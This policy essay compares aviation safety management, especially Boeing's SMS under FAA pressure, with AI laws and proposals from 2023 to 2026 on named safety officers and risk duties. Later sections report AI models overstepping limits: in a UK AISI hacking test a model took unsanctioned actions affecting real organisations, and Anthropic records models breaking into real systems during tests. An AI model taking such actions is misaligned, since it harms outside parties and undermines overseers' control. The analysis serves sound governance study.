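The SMS may have begun to work once the regulator was willing to limit production. The Senate Commerce Committee took a similar view after the expert panel reported, calling for "a real SMS with teeth". The history of the parts-removal instruction offers some support for this view. Boeing had been assessing that hazard for seven months without result when the accident happened. Five months later, under much more pressure to finish the same assessment, it had rewritten the instruction and introduced new training.

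The "move ready" rule is better evidence because it applies risk assessment to a decision that used to depend largely on the schedule. A manager who wants to move an unfinished aircraft now has to explain why the move is safe. The NTSB also reported that the revised indicators had led Boeing to make more targeted risk assessments.

According to the other reading, behaviour changed for reasons other than the SMS. Many of Boeing's most useful measures were conventional quality control, such as structured training and extra inspections. Boeing and Spirit also redesigned the plug so that workers cannot fit the wall panel unless new retaining devices are engaged, and so that removed bolts hang visibly from lanyards. These changes don't require an SMS. The production limit could have improved quality by itself, since a company has less reason to rush an aircraft through the factory when it is not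 allowed to increase output. Boeing also got a new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, in the summer of 2024. OPB (2025) reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy credited him with many safety improvements but said more was needed.

The second reading does not easily explain the years before 2024. Boeing already had a conventional quality system, and a decade of revisions and reminders had not fixed the removals problem. The company needed a way to find out why its corrections kept failing, which is the purpose of safety assurance. NTSB member Michael Graham doubted that Boeing's systems at the time would have prevented a similar accident even if someone had documented the removal properly. He blamed failures in training, quality management and internal auditing as well as in the SMS.

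On balance, the record supports a limited version of the first reading. From 2021 to 2023, the FAA had accepted Boeing's SMS but did not inspect it, and the system made little visible difference in the factory. Outside pressure then produced rapid changes, some of which Boeing made through the SMS. It is impossible to say how much the SMS added, because the accident, the production limit, the extra inspectors and the change of chief executive all came within a few months. The FAA did not need Part 5 to impose any of its restrictions, and Boeing's SMS will not become a legal requirement until May 2027.

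A better test of the SMS will come as the pressure eases. If it works, Boeing should sometimes delay a production increase because of its own indicators, without waiting for the FAA to object. CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month* reported in June 2026 that Ortberg was cautious about raising the rate to 52, which is mildly encouraging. But Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported in September that the rate was taking longer to settle at 47 because wing production had lagged. That delay is little evidence that the SMS works, since a wing shortage would slow any manufacturer, however it managed safety.

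Any change in Boeing's safety culture will also be hard to measure, because there is no reliable baseline. The NTSB had prepared a survey of Boeing's workforce for October 2024, but after a seven-week strike intervened, the board decided that the results would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023, when someone closed the door plug without its bolts. The board instead recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel to review the culture.

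## Named officers and risk duties in AI law and proposals, 2023 to 2026

Boeing changed how it managed safety after a regulator with power over its production began watching it closely. Governments have only recently begun to regulate how AI developers manage safety. Most laws and proposals since 2023 deal with testing models and publishing documents, but several also cover who in the company is responsible for severe risks. None of them lets a regulator reject or remove that person.

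### From licences to transparency

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime for advanced general-purpose models. Developers would have had to maintain programmes for managing risk and reporting incidents, so the licence would have partly resembled an air operator certificate. Congress did not enact the proposal.

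California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to designate senior personnel to oversee their safety protocols. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign a statement of compliance every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

For the next year or so, transparency was the more successful idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, later wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company had backed laws making developers disclose their safety procedures because nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Detailed laws, he argued, might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. This is a reasonable argument against prescribing tests too early, but a weaker one against requiring a company to put someone in charge, because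 a company can do that without knowing what the risks look like.

### The EU's four responsibilities

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with making biological weapons or a loss of human control over a model. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. It doesn't specify who in the company must do this work.

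A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies that detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), acknowledge that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Commitment 8, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides the work into four responsibilities:

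| Responsibility | Task | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks from the company's models and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product |
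| Support and monitoring | Conducting risk assessments, and supporting and monitoring the company's risk management | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | Advising the board on whether the company's risk management is adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The people who create a risk are also responsible for managing it. For example, a head of product who wants to release a model by a certain date must manage the risks of releasing it. Such executives assign parts of this work to managers below them, such as the leaders of particular research areas.

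The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. This executive is responsible for the risk assessments, and someone who also had to deliver a launch would have a reason to interpret them favorably. At Boeing, the managers who accepted the risks of MCAS were also responsible for the schedule. Similarly, under European aviation guidance, an airline's compliance monitoring manager should not be one of its post-holders.

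But the code does not strictly require this separation. It presumes that a company has defined responsibilities clearly enough if it follows the arrangement in the table, as appropriate for the risks of its models. A company could combine the two jobs and argue that it meets the commitment in some other way. For small and medium-sized companies, the presumption requires only that they assign an executive to monitor risk, and that person may also run research.

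The code also doesn't specify how to resolve a disagreement between the two executives. Suppose the chief risk officer concludes that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the head of research thinks the tests exaggerate the danger. The company must use the criteria in its own safety framework to decide whether the risk is acceptable, but the commitment gives neither executive the final decision. In most companies the dispute would probably go to the chief executive, who also wants the model to succeed. An airline's accountable executive has the same conflict of interest, but the airline has at least told the regulator who that person is.

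The code also does not require these executives to control money and staff, as the FAA's accountable executive must. Instead, the company's management bodies must oversee the allocation of suitable resources, including people, money, information and computing power, to everyone with a risk responsibility. Safety teams need computing power to test models, and researchers want the same chips to train new ones. An executive who monitors risk may therefore depend on colleagues for the resources needed to check those colleagues' work.

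Commitment 8 also requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples of such a culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and companies acting on the reports they receive and not retaliating against people who inform the authorities. Many Boeing workers distrusted the company's confidential reporting system, so it makes sense to look at whether staff use a system as well as whether one exists.

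A company that signs the code must describe in its safety framework how it has allocated the four responsibilities. It must give the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, within five business days of approving it. Since the company must approve the framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, the office should normally have about a week to read it before launch. Under Commitment 8, the office does not approve the people chosen, so in aviation's terms the process is closer to declaration than to acceptance.

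### Who signed the code, and what the EU can enforce

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to its models, so it must show by other means that it complies.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

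These powers enforce the Act, not the code. A signatory whose chief risk officer also ran research would lose the presumption that it had met Commitment 8, but would not automatically have broken the law. The Commission would have to show that the company had failed to assess or reduce systemic risks as the Act requires. A poor division of responsibilities could support that case but would probably not be enough by itself.

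Enforcement also depends on the AI Office having staff who can judge whether a company's arrangements work. When the Commission published the code, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations, according to a statement reproduced with the Commission's text. A unit of 100 would have at least six people for each company. But the experts also warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the computing threshold if the Commission did not change it.

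### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, which must include their internal governance practices for implementing it. The act doesn't require them to name an officer, so a company could meet the governance requirement by describing a safety committee without saying who makes the final decision.

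New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, at first went further than California's law by requiring developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Hochul had already agreed on changes with the legislature when she signed it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the resulting amendments align the act with California's law and take effect in January 2027.

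Those amendments probably removed the duty to designate senior personnel. The amended act's list of topics for a safety framework includes internal governance practices, as California's does, but not a designated person. The sponsor's summary, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, contains a similar list. Global Relay, a compliance company, reported that developers must choose a senior person to ensure compliance, but it may have been describing the act before the amendments.

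Even the original wording was much weaker than aviation's. "Senior personnel" could mean several people, each responsible for part of the work, and the act did not require any of them to control a budget or have authority to stop a release.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act's definitions and structure closely follow the other two states' laws. From January 2028, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers its internal governance practices. It must also hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state had required, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

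The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the requirements. The act doesn't directly require companies to designate anyone, but the auditor would probably mention it if a developer hadn't. The word "empowerment" makes this the closest of the three state laws to aviation's approach. An auditor could ask, for example, whether the responsible person has ever delayed a release or who sets that person's budget. The company must publish the auditor's report with appropriate redactions and send the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

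The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and may prefer one that asks easy questions. No audits will be available to learn from until 2028.

Another part of the Illinois act looks more like a licence. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. If the company is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. But the act has no equivalent of the fitness test for American airlines and their owners.

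An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill also required the statement to name three contacts, the first of whom would receive the government's inquiries. That person could be a lawyer with no authority over the company's models. A more useful provision in the same text required large developers to share employees' anonymous safety reports at least once a quarter with all officers and directors except anyone a report accused. This would make it harder for senior managers to claim after an accident that nobody had told them about a problem.

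Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. The act sets penalties for the company but none for the senior people whose empowerment the auditor must assess.

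### Proposals for federal law

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* suggested that developers identify a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for implementing and complying with their safety frameworks. Developers would separately confirm that they had implemented their safety frameworks before releasing a model. If they broke the rules, they would have 30 days to correct the problem.

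In June 2026, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommended that safety frameworks identify the corporate officer "primarily accountable" for implementing them. Developers would certify every year that they had complied and would face civil penalties for material misrepresentation. The proposal covers companies that develop models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

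Requiring the named person to be a corporate officer would normally exclude a junior researcher, because officers are senior managers. But neither proposal requires the officer to control money or staff, or to have a say in releases. The company would make the annual certification, and the officer would not have to sign it. American securities law, by contrast, requires chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their companies' periodic financial reports.

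Amodei published the essay on policy at the same time. He argued that AI regulation should follow the model of agencies like the FAA, and compared AI models to airplanes, which regulators test and can keep out of service. A qualified third party would test the most capable models for four dangers:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control;
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

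The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

This resembles the FAA's type certificate. Amodei doesn't propose an equivalent of the air operator certificate. Anthropic's proposal treats the named officer as a transparency measure, one item in a published document, and doesn't link the officer to the power to block a release.

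OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's framework, doesn't call for a named officer. Instead, large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance, including their internal controls and governance structures. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

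Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's proposal, argues that these limits make the mandatory evaluation closer to advice. Khan adds that few organisations are qualified to audit a frontier developer, and that the developer would hire and pay the auditor. Because there are only about five such companies, the government might do the work faster and more independently itself. The same criticism applies to the audits in Illinois. Judging whether a senior manager has real authority is sensitive, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to soften the findings.

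OpenAI's proposal would also override state laws on the same risks. The Illinois auditor's duty to assess the empowerment of senior personnel could disappear unless Congress wrote an equivalent requirement into the federal law. Anthropic would accept federal law overriding state law only if the federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals, and only on the specific matters it covered.

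The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI in the same week as OpenAI's proposal. The order puts the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, whereas OpenAI would prefer the civilian CAISI, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Khan describes the order's pre-release checks as voluntary, and the order reportedly rules out mandatory licensing. If it does, federal agencies will not create anything like an air operator certificate for AI developers under this order, although Congress still could.

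The government's practice may be less voluntary than the order suggests. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained that the administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models without stating its criteria. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a statute with fixed rules instead. The statute would apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

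Each company would have to name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. The government would set minimum standards for the frameworks and check whether each company follows its own, perhaps eventually with help from private organisations. It would also judge whether each framework is good enough, which only the government could do. A dedicated team would examine each developer's safety practices, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest American banks.

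ARI's proposal would oversee management more thoroughly than any of the other proposals. Under the state laws, a company largely writes its own framework and is held responsible for following it, while ARI's examiners could object that the framework was too weak. They would also see how the company was run month to month. ARI would also require quarterly reports on how far a developer has automated its own research, and an extra report within four business days of any important change. It modelled these reports on those that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but left out the requirement that executives personally certify them.

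### The officers developers already have

Some developers gave safety responsibilities to particular people or committees before any law required it. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, to comply with California's law and as its public summary under the EU code. The framework names no individual. OpenAI OpCo LLC, the American company, is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code.

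Several people and groups may propose changes to the document, including the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and a Safety Advisory Group. The legal department oversees updates to it. Important changes go to the Irish company's board and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. They have formal authority over the subsidiary, but OpenAI's American operations presumably develop the models, and it isn't clear how the directors could make the parent company delay one. Aviation regulators have the same concern about an accountable executive whose parent company controls the budget. The public framework is only a summary, so the version the AI Office receives may explain this better.

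The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't identify who makes the final decision to release a model, and refers readers to OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release a model, and is responsible for providing resources for safety work. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. As written, this role is quite close to aviation's accountable executive, because the same person makes the final decision and can pay for safeguards.

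Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023. Under the October 2024 version of its safety policy, this officer and the chief executive together approve decisions on training and releasing models, and the officer oversees whether the company provides enough resources to carry out the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over the role that month.

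Kaplan's two jobs show the tension that the EU code is meant to address. A chief science officer has the seniority and technical knowledge to be taken seriously, and under the code could be a suitable owner of the risks that research creates. But if the same person also led the monitoring of those risks, Anthropic could not rely on the code's presumption and would need to give the monitoring to another executive or justify a different arrangement.

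Google relies more on groups. Its February 2025 safety framework provides for bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council to review the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. A council can draw on more expertise than one person, but it is harder to hold its members individually responsible for a bad decision.

### What a regulator can do about the person named

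The laws and proposals differ in whom a company must name and how much a regulator can learn about that person:

| Text | Who must answer for safety | What a regulator could do about the choice |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, 2025 | A board committee and several executives | Read how the company has allocated responsibilities |
| California's act, 2025 | No particular person | Read the company's description of its governance |
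| New York's act, as first signed in 2025 | Senior personnel | Nothing specific |
| Illinois's act, 2026 | No particular person | Read an auditor's assessment of the senior personnel's powers |
| Anthropic's proposal, 2026 | One corporate officer | Read the name in the safety framework |
| OpenAI's proposal, 2026 | No particular person | Nothing specific, although auditors would examine governance |
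| ARI's proposal, 2026 | One officer | Examine the company's safety practices |

None of these AI laws and proposals lets a regulator reject a candidate, as European aviation authorities can with post-holders, or order a company to replace someone who performs badly.

The FAA does not have to approve an aircraft manufacturer's accountable executive either, but it can object if the company names someone who lacks the powers Part 5 requires. The American AI proposals that call for an officer do not define the officer's powers, so a regulator would have little basis to object.

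A regulator that could block a model's release could still influence a developer's choice of safety officer, because the developer might replace a weak officer to regain the regulator's confidence. Anthropic suggests an option that would limit this influence by letting the regulator act only on four listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Having a safety officer without a budget or authority is not on the list.

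ARI's examiners would be better placed to challenge a company over its officer's authority, because they would inspect safety practices directly and the government could penalise a company whose framework fell below its standards. The blueprint lets the regulator decide whether those standards should cover the officer's authority.

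## Which aviation requirements would work for frontier AI developers

Some of aviation's requirements would work for frontier AI developers almost unchanged, but others need technical knowledge that doesn't exist yet and would mostly produce paperwork without it. Aviation's licence conditions assume that an airline follows detailed technical rules and can draw on decades of records about how aircraft fail. A frontier AI developer has few such rules. It keeps enormous records of what its models do, but nobody knows which recorded events are warnings of a catastrophe.

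### The case for copying aviation

Cary Coglianese, who set out the theory of management-based regulation with David Lazer, has since applied it to AI. Coglianese and Colton Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed technical rules, which they compare to guardrails. They prefer "leashes", meaning duties to manage risk that leave a company some freedom under human oversight. A duty to look for hazards would last longer than a law prescribing particular tests for dangerous models, which could be out of date before it took effect. But a regulator has to oversee how the company manages risk, which the FAA did not do with Boeing's voluntary SMS.

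Lawmakers would still have to decide what managing the risk involves. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) offers a detailed answer drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. A developer would search for hazards, set a limit on acceptable risk, add safeguards until the risk fell below the limit, and give each risk a named owner. The board would oversee senior managers' decisions, and an independent audit team would challenge those decisions. Campos and colleagues found that developers' safety policies generally made no use of the literature on risk management and set no clear limit on risk. If companies have skipped steps that are standard in other dangerous industries, there is a good case for requiring them.

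Other supporters favour cooperation within the industry. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, where groups of companies helped to improve safety. The Oxford study also makes five recommendations to AI industry groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators. Such groups can use expertise that governments lack and can start work without waiting for a law. But AI's voluntary schemes, unlike aviation's, do not operate alongside a regulator that can take away a company's licence.

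Whether a requirement would transfer depends on what it relies on in aviation:

| Requirement | What it relies on in aviation | What frontier AI developers have |
|---|---|---|
| One executive with final authority | A decision-maker who controls money and staff | Usually the same, but computing power matters too |
| A regulator's acceptance of named managers | Recognised qualifications and competent inspectors | No licences for the work and few people able to judge it |
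| A safety manager with a direct line to the top | Access and independence | Nothing prevents it |
| Hazard identification | Long experience of how aircraft fail | Many small failures on record, and no catastrophe |
| Agreed levels of acceptable risk | Technical standards and known failure rates | Neither |
| Monitoring after release | Recorded data and known warning signs | Better data, but uncertain warning signs |
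| Review of every significant change | Agreement on what is significant | Frequent changes and no agreed list |
| Confidential reporting | Employees who trust the system | Employees with the same doubts |
| Sharing hazards between companies | Little advantage in keeping a hazard secret | Close rivals with valuable secrets |
| Power to suspend the licence | A licence | No licence in most places |

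### The people in charge

Frontier AI developers could easily name one executive with final authority, since top executives already decide whether to release a model, as at OpenAI. The FAA's definition of an accountable executive would need to include control over computing power as well as money and staff, because an executive who couldn't move chips from training to testing couldn't do the job.

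The FAA's definition of an accountable executive is harder to apply to a developer inside a larger company. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, for example, and its head may not have the final say on how many chips it gets. The accountable executive would then have to be someone higher up at Alphabet, even if that person knew much less about AI.

Some doubters point out that founders may control the boards that are supposed to oversee them, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta through his majority of the votes. This is a bigger problem for rules that depend on board oversight, as the EU code partly does, than for the accountable executive requirement. Aviation rules require an executive whom no colleague can overrule, and leave it to the regulator to restrain that person. Anthropic has a trust that chooses some of its directors, which should make the board more independent. But according to Mowshowitz's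 *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report and had not done so.

A regulator needs criteria for judging managers before it can accept or reject them. The FAA can check a proposed director of maintenance's certificate and recent experience. Nobody issues a licence for evaluating AI models, and the models of six years ago had little in common with today's, so a candidate with a long record may know less about current risks than a colleague who joined last year.

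The FAA has only a general test of competence for an airline's director of safety. An AI regulator could use a similar test to address the further objection that few officials could judge a developer's candidate. It could also check things that take no technical knowledge, such as whether the candidate has enough time for the job, also runs product launches, or helped cause another developer to lose its licence.

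Governments can also hire technical staff, as Britain has done at its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. In August 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had the skill to run the test and recognise the problem, but it had also deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. Expert testers can therefore create hazards too.

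A regulator overseeing about a dozen developers would need far fewer inspectors than the FAA has, but it would have to compete with the developers' salaries. Many of its best recruits would also come from the companies they would inspect. Aviation's two-year limit on former inspectors representing airlines doesn't address this, because it covers only people who leave the regulator for industry.

The simplest requirement to copy would be a safety manager who reports directly to the accountable executive. The company would only have to set up that reporting line and bar the safety manager from also running research or product development. But Boeing had a chief aerospace safety officer when the door plug blew out, so the post guarantees little by itself. It would also help to require the accountable executive to answer the safety manager's objections in writing.

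### Hazards without a history

Aircraft engineers know how to look for hazards because they have agreed on a long process for it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, simplify it to eight steps:

1. Describe the environment in which the system will work.
2. State what the system must do there.
3. Look for circumstances in which it could cause harm.
4. Write safety requirements, such as a maximum failure rate.
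5. Check that those requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the finished system meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Combine the evidence into an argument that the system is safe enough to use.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure at step 7. Failures occur earlier, mainly at step 5, when engineers wrongly conclude that their requirements cover the hazards. Boeing made this mistake when it let one sensor control MCAS.

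A developer of general-purpose AI has trouble with nearly every step. Steps 1 to 5 are difficult because the developer doesn't know everywhere customers will use its model, and steps 6 and 7 are difficult because nobody fully understands how a trained model produces its behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby think that developers rely on weaker methods, such as asking testers to provoke bad behaviour and then adjusting the model, and compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse.

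This is a serious objection to treating an SMS as a substitute for technical standards, but a weaker one to hazard identification, which companies can do with incomplete knowledge. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which methods from aviation and medical devices found hazards in machine-learning systems, although companies also had to keep monitoring after release. A developer can also put a simple barrier around a system it doesn't understand. Nuclear reactor operators watch a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, and protection systems act on them without complete information about the core. Similarly, a developer can block an AI agent's connections to the internet without knowing why the agent might try to connect.

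AI developers also have data on small failures, and their records can be more complete than an airline's. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents and missed a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other cases as severe.

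Small failures are harder for AI developers to interpret than for airlines. A hard landing is a milder version of a runway accident, and airlines rarely have to argue about whether it is a safety event. It is much less clear whether a break-in during a badly configured test is a milder version of a model escaping human control. The models involved had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. According to a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later retreated from the letter.

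For some dangers, one failure may be catastrophic. A developer can use its SMS to count blocked requests for help with biological weapons, but society can't wait for attacks to learn how often the blocks fail. Aviation rules require designers to show in advance that the worst failures are extremely unlikely. An AI law would likewise need to require models to pass tests before anyone uses them widely, and management rules could only supplement those tests.

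### How much risk is acceptable

Campos and colleagues describe a process in which a developer, or preferably a regulator, first sets a limit on risk. The developer then chooses measurable signs of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and measurable signs that the safeguards work, such as the share of malicious requests they block. If a model's hacking score passes a certain level, the safeguards must block a certain share of such requests to keep the risk within the limit, and a more capable model needs better safeguards.

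In aviation, the regulator requires any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone could never establish this, because to be 95% confident, an engineer would need about three times that many hours, or 3 billion, without a failure. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for more than 340,000 years. Engineers instead add backups and calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of parts. That calculation is not possible for an AI model, which has no parts with known failure rates.

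Campos and colleagues suggest that developers could begin with a scenario and a probability. In one of their examples, the chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure must not exceed 10% a year. If the risk stayed at that limit for ten years, the chance of at least one such attack would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Few people would accept a 65% chance if someone put it to them this way. That is a reason to publish such limits, since developers otherwise set them implicitly through the safeguards they choose. But, as with the risk matrix, the estimates compared with the limit would come largely from expert opinion, so an inspector would struggle to challenge an estimate that dropped just before a launch.

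Sceptics fear that safety management routines become symbolic. If a procedure takes a lot of time and doesn't fit the work, staff fill in the forms and carry on, and eventually nobody notices that a step has become meaningless. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. The best protection is to copy fewer of aviation's procedures. A regulator should probably leave out the risk matrix for catastrophes that have never happened, because its coloured grid makes a guess look like a measurement. It could instead ask the company to write down the scenario, the evidence and the name of whoever accepted the risk.

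### Changes and monitoring

A developer may change a model, its safeguards or its tools several times between an inspector's visits. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the period up to 15 July. An outside review of one part of the report appeared on 20 October, almost 14 weeks after that period ended.

Airlines also change constantly, and they handle most changes through their safety management systems. AI developers could do the same if the law defined which changes require a new risk assessment. A sensible list would include a more capable model, new permissions for an existing model (such as internet access), a new group of users, and the removal of a safeguard. Developers would only need to record minor changes. An auditor could then easily spot an omission like Boeing's with MCAS.

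Speed is also less of an obstacle if developers prepare early. Campos and colleagues propose analysing the dangers, setting the limits and planning the safeguards before the final training run, which would leave only the measurements and an open-ended search for unexpected dangers. This works best if the new model resembles the forecast. If it doesn't, the developer would have to redo the analysis when it most wants to launch.

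Monitoring after release would work well for frontier AI developers, and it doesn't require a theory of how catastrophes happen. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on the contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A developer's safety assurance could include sending a forbidden test request through every route into its models each day and checking that the filter blocks it. This would be cheap, and an inspector with modest technical knowledge could check the results.

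### Reports from staff and warnings to rivals

Confidential reporting would need little adaptation for AI developers. Their researchers and engineers see failed tests, rushed reviews and missing safeguards long before a regulator does, and they have the same reasons as Boeing's workers to keep quiet. A developer would need a channel that keeps a reporter's manager out of the investigation, and a way to tell the reporter what came of the report. Staff may also hold shares whose value depends on the next launch, so the option to report to an outside body, such as the regulator, would be useful.

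Sharing information about hazards between companies is harder, but it would help. All four incidents at Anthropic, for example, occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, which other developers might also use. Under a rule like the FAA's, a company would have to notify the partner but not competitors who might have the same problem. In aviation, competitors do much of their sharing through voluntary programmes like those that Simpson and colleagues recommend.

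Competition limits what such a programme could achieve in AI. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers have tried a private scheme for sharing evidence and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons. Competitors learn about each other's methods mainly from what they publish, which rarely contains enough detail for others to copy the methods. Cotra, who works for the evaluator METR, would prefer developers to publish more, partly because outside scientists could then help to develop safety standards.

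A narrow duty to share hazards might avoid most of the difficulty. A developer could warn others that a certain test environment leaks onto the internet, or that a type of attack defeats a common filter, without disclosing how it trains its models. Security companies routinely exchange such warnings. But some evidence about risk is itself a trade secret, especially evidence of how much AI speeds up a company's own research. The duty would probably not work for that evidence, and only a regulator could see the details.

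### The power to stop a company

Boeing changed most when the FAA limited its production, and AI developers would probably also take a safety manager more seriously if a regulator could halt a launch. A licence also lets the regulator withhold permission at the start, when the company is most willing to make changes.

Suspending an entire AI developer would be drastic because hospitals, banks and government agencies may rely on its models. A government that regards AI as a matter of national security might never be willing to do it. A suspension also could not recall a model once the company has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download, so the regulator would have to act before publication.

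The FAA usually has options between doing nothing and grounding everyone, and an AI regulator should too. It could let a developer keep serving existing models while blocking a new one, or limit how many agents the company runs internally. Developers can slow one activity without closing down. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that, to improve safety, they had slowed reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. A limit that cost the company money every week would work much like the cap on 737 production.

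### What outside reviewers can find today

These requirements would work only if someone outside the company could judge its safety management. The best evidence that this is possible comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that one of them did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

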